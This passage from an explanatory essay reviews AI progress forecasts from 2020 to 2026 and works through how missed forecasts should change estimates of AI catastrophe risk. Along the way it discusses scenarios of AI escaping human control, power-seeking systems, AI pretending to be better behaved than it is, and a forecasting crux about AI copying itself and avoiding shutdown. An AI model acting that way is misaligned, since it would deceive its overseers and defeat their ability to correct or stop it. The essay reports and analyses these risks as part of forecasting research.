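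Yudkowsky objected at the time that Cotra's whole method was unsound and that human-level AI would probably come sooner. He seems to have been right that the forecast date was too late. He also expected that researchers might get there through some new kind of AI that the calculation left out, but that has not happened. Progress has come mostly from more computation and better use of it, as Cotra assumed.

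A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that Cotra's date was late because an earlier one would have sounded absurd in 2020, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the answer looked respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose, since there was only one suitable study when she wrote. The reader pointed out that she later moved her date to around 2040 by changing about five other inputs, so she did have some room. Neither could prove the point. Critics usually accuse worried researchers of exaggerating, but this reader suspected Cotra of toning her forecast down.

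### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, many worried forecasters had adjusted to faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people on their survey forecasts for 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. Cotra came third.

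| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
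| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks and much too low on revenue. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three, the sort of mistake Mock meant when he said that the advocates misjudge politics.

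Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later. People can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, has forecast AGI for the early 2030s, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore can't show which of them is right. Most respondents also came from one community worried about AI, so the survey has no unworried group for comparison.

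Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public expected the slowest progress and were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic and that people should have taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code fits that pattern.

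Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of falling for hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. In August 2025 he forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but a model scored 53% a year earlier. His forecast of how long a task AI could complete reliably has held up better. The results for three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

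He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Almost no one forecast the advances in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, which mathematicians have yet to validate. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted one in July 2025, and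 Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy". In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Todd is assessing his own work, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. His strongest evidence is the surveys, because other people collected those answers in advance. They support his main claim that the usual error was to expect too little progress.

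Sceptics have shortened their forecasts as well. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people who dismissed AI risk used to argue that there was no evidence AI would become very advanced within, say, 30 years. In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% that very advanced AI would arrive by 2036. Few people who follow the field closely would now find that estimate bold.

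People who worry about AI do not necessarily accept the earliest forecasts. Redwood Research works on preventing AI from escaping human control, yet in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* it expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programmers early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other governments step in and humanity survives.

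Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he published year-by-year predictions up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, calls them a garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed.

Many readers took AI 2027 to mean that its authors expected AGI in 2027. The authors meant it as the most likely course of events, and the most likely year for an event can be well before the year by which it will probably have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 45% spread over later years or never. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the forecaster still sees a 77% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027 or never. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030.

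When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. For these forecasts they used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In their launch post they called themselves "highly uncertain, of course".

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its date for the end of the world. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the team as "backpedaling". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that journalists had compared the mode of the earlier forecast with the median of a later one, which made the change look bigger than it was. The team admitted that it had not made its medians prominent. The misreading was also easy to make because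 Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, while he and his colleagues were drafting the scenario.

Their medians did move later in 2025, and then earlier again:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 (in December) | 2050 (in July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
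| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The delay was partly due to an error in their own model and partly to a controlled trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates came forward again. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and the forecasters now thought this length was doubling every four to four and a half months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. Programmers were also paying for AI agents in large numbers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

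The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the prediction, but models scored worse than predicted on fixing software, and AI was speeding up AI research less than the project had thought. The project also found an error in a graph it had used to publicise the scenario. Progress on long programming tasks was 66% as fast as that graph predicted, but about as fast as a corrected version predicted.

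By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the authors had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores that had disappointed in mid-2025. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also lists the authors' errors. The largest was expecting the public to become much more concerned about AI. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects into one, but it doesn't seem to have done so. They had expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026, but they doubt that any company is.

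In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

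In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under half. He worries that some people are overreacting to one report, and asks why they needed it when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. His complaint has some merit. A forecaster who pushes a date back two years in 2025 and brings it forward again in 2026 is responding to evidence, but swings that large suggest that nobody should rely heavily on the latest date.

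### Sacks and the missing front-runner

Sacks drew his conclusion in August 2025, when GPT-5 turned out to be a modest improvement rather than the leap some people had expected. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his argument in full. Sacks wrote that the "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". His evidence against this was that the leading models were close, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, agreed, though he liked GPT-5 more than most people did.

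Disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor guide to AI progress in 2025. In the middle of the year, the best model scored only 74.5% on fixing software, below the 85% that AI 2027 had predicted. GPT-5 was a small improvement, but other models were improving too, and by December models had reached almost exactly the scores on research problems and mathematics that the 421 worried forecasters had expected.

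Sacks was right that no take-off had happened, since a company that had achieved one would not be overtaken a few months later. But AI 2027 had put the take-off in 2027, so its absence in 2025 could not refute the scenario. His evidence counts more heavily against the lead that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had imagined for the top company, which was three to nine months. Their own grading puts the real lead at zero to two months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar mistake in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. He expected open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this as the only clear failure among the essay's eight main predictions, with three on track, two open and two too early to grade.

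Fifteen months later the companies are still overtaking one another. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, Zvi called OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He still did most of his work with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5, because he thought Astra had become cleverer but in many ways less useful. Google's new Gemini Neon was also getting good reviews. Sacks's description of the market has held up better than most forecasts from 2025.

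His inference from it has held up less well. Several companies can speed up together, in which case none will pull away, however fast they go. There are signs that this is happening. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, reports that on 14 October Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. It adds that in November OpenAI rated its newest Astra model "High" for the ability to improve AI. Together with METR's estimate for Anthropic, these reports suggest that AI is contributing noticeably to AI research at three leading companies.

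How much AI speeds up AI research is hard to say. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at writing software, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. But people are bad at judging this. METR's first trial found AI slowed programmers down, and a later METR study found a gain of only 4–20%, though METR thought that figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Faster programming also speeds up research less than it seems, since researchers must still wait for experiments that need scarce computing power.

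Even METR's central estimate does not show a take-off. Lifland and his colleagues calculate from it that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and no one has yet shown that any company can sustain a twofold speed-up. Critics can fairly say that the runaway part of the theory remains unproven. Sacks went further, calling the theory wrong, although he allowed that the situation "could change".

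He also thought the close race was good, because rival companies would keep one another in check. But the close race makes each company afraid to slow down alone, a problem the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to solve.

### The economic upheaval that has not arrived

Hanania makes the strongest criticism of the forecasters, which is that AI has improved rapidly without transforming the economy or daily life. This is puzzling if AI can do what its makers claim, and it becomes more puzzling with each new benchmark record.

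Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on employment or economic output so far. The revenue of AI companies is the one economic measure that has beaten nearly every forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two had passed $100 billion by July. That is still only about a third of 1% of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. An industry can grow very fast for years before it has a visible effect on national statistics.

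Hanania's criticism does not apply to forecasters who never predicted an early upheaval. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and most of the forecasters he compared expected the same. In AI 2027, the crucial events happen inside one company's research department, before most industries have reorganised around the technology. Normal employment figures in 2026 are roughly what these forecasters predicted. The criticism does apply to company heads who have spoken as if mass unemployment were close, though the period Amodei gave for his warning about office jobs has not ended.

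Hanania's point still raises a doubt about judging AI by its test scores. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch, thinks models are becoming impressive as fast as those who expected rapid progress predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. One reason may be that tests are simpler than real jobs. The problems in RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas an AI researcher deals with millions of lines of code and several projects at once. A model can therefore beat human experts on the test and still be unable to replace them. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by eWeek, thinks a scenario like AI 2027 would need AI with far more practical skill, and that institutions, infrastructure and politics slow everything down.

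If AI struggles with the messiness of ordinary office work, it may also struggle to run a war or seize a government, and people who fear catastrophe need to explain why that would not protect us. Part of the answer is that some of the delay in using AI comes from people, who have to agree to use it, learn how it works and change their habits. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a good tool, but hackers don't need the hospital's agreement to use AI against it.

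Research inside AI companies is a better test than the wider economy, because these companies have the most skilled AI users and strong reasons to adopt it quickly. If AI makes their research several times faster over the next two years, slow adoption elsewhere will look like the main reason for Hanania's puzzle. If benchmark scores keep climbing but research at these companies doesn't speed up, his doubt will also apply to the claim that AI is about to start improving itself.

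## How far a missed forecast should lower a belief in risk

A missed forecast should lower someone's belief in AI risk only as far as that belief depended on whatever the forecast got wrong. Critics such as Mock think the misses discredit the whole case for worry, and Russell answers that the case never depended on the dates. Either could be right, depending on how a person arrived at their estimate of the risk, and simple probability shows how much the estimate should change.

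### Separating the date from the danger

Estimates of AI risk usually give a date, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. That figure combines judgments about when dangerously capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it exists. The danger also depends on the safeguards in place at the time, which could be better or worse in 2040 than in 2030.

To calculate the overall figure, a forecaster takes each possible arrival date, multiplies the chance of arrival then by the chance of catastrophe given arrival then, and adds up the results:

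*Chance of catastrophe by the deadline = sum, over arrival dates, of (chance of arrival on that date × chance of catastrophe by the deadline, given arrival on that date and the safeguards of that time)*

Suppose a forecaster gives dangerous AI a 20% chance of arriving in the 2020s and a 40% chance in the 2030s. She thinks it would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if it came in the 2020s, but only 20% in the 2030s because researchers would have had longer to prepare. She therefore puts the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 6% plus 8%, or 14%.

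If she then decides that AI won't arrive in the 2020s and moves all of that 20% into the 2030s, her total falls to 12%. If she moves it beyond 2040, the total falls to 8%, but much of the risk she has removed is only postponed. In both cases she has changed her mind about dates but learned nothing new about what the AI would do.

### How much a miss counts

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and a credence of 60% is the same as odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The rule is:

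*New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If a missed forecast was equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the miss should not change the odds.

The next three examples use invented numbers. In the first, someone gives 50% credence to each of two models of AI progress. Dangerous AI has a 60% chance of arriving within three years on the fast model and a 10% chance on the slow one. Three years pass and it doesn't arrive. The chance of that was 40% on the fast model and 90% on the slow one, so the likelihood ratio for the fast model is 40/90, or about 0.44. The odds of the fast model being right fall from 1:1 to 0.44:1, which lowers the person's credence in it from 50% to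 about 31%.

That is a large change of mind about timing. But if the person thinks the AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe on either model, their estimate of the risk if it arrives is still 20% after the miss. This is the situation Russell has in mind.

The missed forecast still lowers the near-term risk. At the start, the chance of arrival within three years was 35%, the average of the two models' 60% and 10%, and the chance of both an arrival in that period and a resulting catastrophe was 7%. If each model implies the same chance for the next three years, these figures fall to about 25% and 5%. The miss matters less over longer periods. If those chances repeat every three years, the risk from arrivals within 24 years of the start falls only from about 16% to 13%, even though three of those years have passed.

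Russell's position also depends on the danger being the same whether AI comes quickly or slowly, which many advocates deny. Suppose the person thinks the risk would be 30% on the fast model, because people would have little time to prepare, and 10% on the slow one. The average risk, if AI arrives, was 20% before the miss and is about 16% after it, because the slow and safer model has become more credible. By Amodei's reasoning about extra time for alignment research, a forecast that turns out too early is a reason to expect less danger as well as a later date, provided researchers use the time.

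### Misses that reflect on the forecaster

In the second invented example, a reader who cannot judge the technical arguments relies on a forecaster who has predicted AGI by a certain year and warns of catastrophe. The reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the forecaster's general picture of AI is sound.

| | If the picture is sound | If the picture is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's credence before the miss | 60% | 40% |
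| Chance that the forecast misses | 30% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 20% | 2% |
| Reader's credence after the miss | 36% | 64% |

Before the deadline, the reader's estimate of the risk is 60% of 20% plus 40% of 2%, or 12.8%. The forecast then misses. The likelihood ratio is 30/80, or 0.375, so the odds that the picture is sound fall from 1.5 to about 0.56, a credence of 36%. The reader's estimate of the risk falls by a third, to 8.5%, although they have learned nothing directly about what powerful AI would do.

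If the forecast had come true, the reader's credence in the picture would have risen to 84% and the risk to 17.1%. The reader thought a hit and a miss equally likely, and the average of 17.1% and 8.5% is 12.8%, the estimate they started with. This holds for any consistent set of beliefs, because a person who expected evidence to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already. So anyone who would cite a hit as a reason to trust the forecaster about danger has to accept a miss as a reason to trust them less. Kokotajlo's admirers, who often point to how well his 2021 predictions turned out, can't also say that his misses have no bearing on the risk.

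How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely a sound forecaster was to miss. If that chance had been 60% instead of 30%, the reader's estimate would have fallen only to about 11.5%. The forecaster's stated confidence also limits the fall. When Kokotajlo published AI 2027, his median for AGI was 2028, so he gave at least an even chance that 2027 would end without it. If it does, the odds that his view is right should fall by half at most, and by less if his critics' view also allowed some chance of AGI in 2027. Someone who had called AGI by the end of 2027 nearly certain would lose almost all credibility.

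A second miss with the same probabilities would bring the reader's estimate to about 5%, and a third to about 3%. More misses can't push it below 2%, because that is the risk the reader sees even if the forecaster is completely wrong. To justify a lower estimate, critics need a separate argument that powerful AI would be safe, because discrediting the forecaster doesn't show that.

### When a miss carries over

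A missed forecast can weaken the case for a risk when both rest on the same premise. Suppose someone predicts AGI by 2027 because they expect AI to take over AI research, and fears catastrophe because safeguards couldn't keep up with the faster progress that would follow. If 2027 passes without AGI because AI turned out to be little help to researchers, both the prediction and the fear lose support. If a chip shortage delayed it, the reason for the fear mostly remains.

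Some of the misses described earlier affect only the predicted date. Cotra's forecast was too late because of her figure for algorithmic progress, and how dangerous AGI would be doesn't depend on that figure. Other misses affect the estimated danger, but they don't always lower it. The AI 2027 team overestimated the leading company's head start. A company with a shorter lead has less time to stop and fix a problem, so on the team's own reasoning this miss should probably make them more worried.

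A missed forecast can also weaken belief in the danger when people accepted both the date and the danger because they trusted the same expert. Most voters and legislators are in this position, since they can't check the arguments themselves. They see only that the expert was wrong, and may reasonably lower their trust in everything the expert says about AI. The same miss can justify a smaller update for a specialist who sees exactly which input was wrong and can correct it and keep the rest.

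Some evidence suggests that people's fears of different catastrophes share a source beyond the arguments for each. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of several kinds of catastrophe and finds that people who worry about one tend to worry about the others, even when the dangers seem unrelated. For one catastrophe with no obvious link to AI, the third of forecasters most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. The author thinks it more likely that the specialists were too pessimistic than that the superforecasters were too optimistic.

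If a gloomy temperament leads people to predict both early dates and high risk, a run of missed dates is a reason to discount their risk estimates too. But people could also worry more because they know more about how things go wrong, and participants' accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. So the link through temperament is plausible but weak, and probably justifies a modest discount at most.

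### When disaster was only ever a small possibility

In the third invented example, a theory implies a 10% chance of an AI disaster by now, its rival implies no chance, and no disaster has happened. The probability of no disaster was 90% under the theory and 100% under its rival, so the odds on the theory should be multiplied by 0.9. Someone who gave the theory a 50% probability should now give it about 47%.

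If a theory implies a separate 10% chance of disaster in each period, one quiet period is weak evidence against the theory, so advocates shouldn't dismiss that evidence and critics shouldn't treat it as decisive. Ten quiet periods would cut the odds to about a third of what they were, lowering a credence of 50% to 26%. If the theory had implied a 90% chance of disaster in a single period, one quiet period would have lowered the credence from 50% to 9%.

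Many advocates hold views that imply less than a 10% chance of disaster so far. They think the danger begins with systems that are better than people at planning, research and persuasion, which nobody has built. On that view, the chance of disaster from GPT-4 or its immediate successors was close to zero, so the absence of one should barely change their estimate of the risk. These advocates should also accept that the years without a disaster aren't evidence for their view, and that they have to support it in some other way.

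### Which of Carlsmith's premises concern dates

Real arguments about AI risk have more parts than these examples. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked, broke one of the best-known arguments into six premises and gave a credence to each. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve. He set the deadline at 2070 to keep in mind that many readers would live to see whether he was right.

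Each credence in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Does it concern dates? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Yes, it is a timing forecast |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Only through the time available for research |
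| 4. Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Partly, since it must happen before the deadline |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Partly, for the same reason |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | No |

The product of the six credences is about 5%. Without the first premise, it is 7.9%, roughly Carlsmith's estimate of the risk if such systems become feasible by 2070.

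If a run of missed forecasts persuaded him to halve the first credence, his total would also halve, to about 2.6%, but the 7.9% would stay the same. He wrote that the main arguments don't require the systems to arrive within any particular period, and that a later deadline, or assuming that they will arrive, would raise his figure.

So far, missed forecasts have tended to raise estimates of risk. Carlsmith's 65% credence in his first premise, which concerns timing, drew partly on Open Philanthropy's forecasting work, and, as described earlier, AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. Raising that credence to 95% would lift his overall estimate to 7.5%. By May 2022 he had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A change of view about timing can't explain the whole increase, because even complete certainty about the first premise gives only 7.9%. He must also have become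 more pessimistic about a later premise or about routes to catastrophe that his list leaves out.

A missed forecast can weaken the later premises, but only if it was about them. Carlsmith hesitated over the third premise partly because he didn't know how often AI systems would pretend to be better behaved than they were. Someone who wrongly predicted widespread deception by 2025 would therefore have learned something about that premise, but very little if they had wrongly predicted AGI instead.

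Carlsmith was also cautious about the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower answer. And because catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, the product understates the risk. His result ranged from about 1% with optimistic credences to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Someone whose estimates vary this much can say whether one missed forecast should count for a lot, a little or nothing, but not that it should take them from 12.8% to 8.5%.

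Two of his doubts make missed forecasts more relevant than the table suggests. He suspected that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong, often in ways their authors never discussed. Each failed scenario from people who think as he does adds a little support to that suspicion. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI with already shared his concern. When friends form their estimates together, their agreement adds little evidence, and one person's mistake is more likely to affect the others.

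### Asking both sides what would change their minds

People's own estimates are more informative than invented numbers. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change the views of one side or the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

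Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online and on video calls, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

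They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
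| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Two months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, which isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. They expected better safeguards, rather than later or less capable AI. Debates about when AI will arrive tend to leave safeguards out.

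The two sides mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its chance of arrival puts the risk, if such AI arrives, at roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried. If the arrival of this kind of AI were the only question about timing, a missed date would barely affect the disagreement.

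But the participants disagreed widely about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' 30% for at least one of several severe outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A good part of the argument over risk this century is therefore about how long AI would take to go from outperforming people at most jobs to dominating them. The near-agreement doesn't show that the groups differ only over dates, because the list of outcomes is much broader than the catastrophe they were asked about before 2100. If there is still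 no sign of AI dominating people in 2060, the worried group should lower its estimate for 2100 considerably.

Public arguments follow a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that guests' disagreements about existential risk were mainly about forecasts and what would cause what, and seldom about current facts or values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks lasting control of superintelligence is impossible, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. A missed date would bear on their disagreement about speed but not the one about recovery. The researchers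 used software to infer premises that speakers left unstated, so their account of any one speaker deserves some caution.

### The cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them answerable by 2030, and tested the best ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The researchers calculated what each participant's risk estimate should be if it didn't. The table gives the median answers for five cruxes. The medians come from different people, so the numbers in each row are not exactly consistent with one another.

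| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself unaided and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Highly respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
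| US economic growth averages more than 4% from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI writes academic articles and codes popular apps on its own | 20% / 5% | 21% / 21% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

The economic question bears directly on Hanania's complaint that AI has not transformed the economy. Faster growth before 2030 would not have changed the risk estimate of the median person in either the worried or the sceptical group. Neither group thought that a short burst of growth, or its absence, revealed much about whether AI would eventually escape control. Since the sceptics gave the same answer, it is weak evidence for a critic's claim that the worried group had made its view immune to the evidence. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions, so the answers are first impressions.

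The question about METR was the best crux for bringing the two sides together. The researchers expected its resolution to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The gap would narrow so little mainly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Even if METR did report one, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk only to 1%.

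Individual participants could move further. To show how informative people's best questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues described an illustrative participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to the original 25%. An illustrative sceptic who starts at 1% would rise to 3.37% or fall to 0.41%. At least half of the people in each group named a question roughly that informative or more so.

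The worried participants could name evidence that would reassure them, in some cases a great deal. But the questions whose answers would change their estimates most were mostly about alignment, so a date passing without AGI would not have been their main source of reassurance. The sceptics' low estimates put a stricter limit on how much they could expect to change their minds. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise their estimate to 1%, because otherwise it should already be higher than 0.1%.

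Both groups' most informative questions included whether people they respected would change their minds. The researchers thought the more likely reason was that participants would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though conformity could also explain it. Either way, the reader in the second invented example reacted to a miss because of the same link through trust. An expert who publicly revises an estimate after a failed forecast may influence others more than the failure did.

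Most of the questions will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has left open how much more trust a group deserves about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030. By the reasoning above, the group deserves more trust only if it was right for reasons that also bear on the danger from AI. For example, a superforecaster might correctly expect modest economic growth because institutions adopt new tools slowly. That would show good judgement about institutions, but not necessarily about dangerous AI.

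The institute's related project from 2022 to 2023 suggests that the answers to most popular forecasting questions would reveal little about the danger from AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned their responses into 75 questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, then judged how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers compared some of these questions with the ones that attracted the most forecasters on two prediction websites.

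Each question's score is the amount a person would learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn by finding out for certain whether AI would cause extinction. A question about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 and meeting an ineffectual response scored 6.3%. One about AI systems shutting many people out of elections, bank accounts or the internet by 2030 scored 3.6%. Among the popular questions, the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor over whether a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person, scored 0.27%, and one about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. With only eight people judging, the exact figures don't mean much, but the difference is wide. These forecasters expected to learn far more about extinction risk from whether people failed to contain harm caused by AI than from whether human-level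 AI arrived by a particular date.

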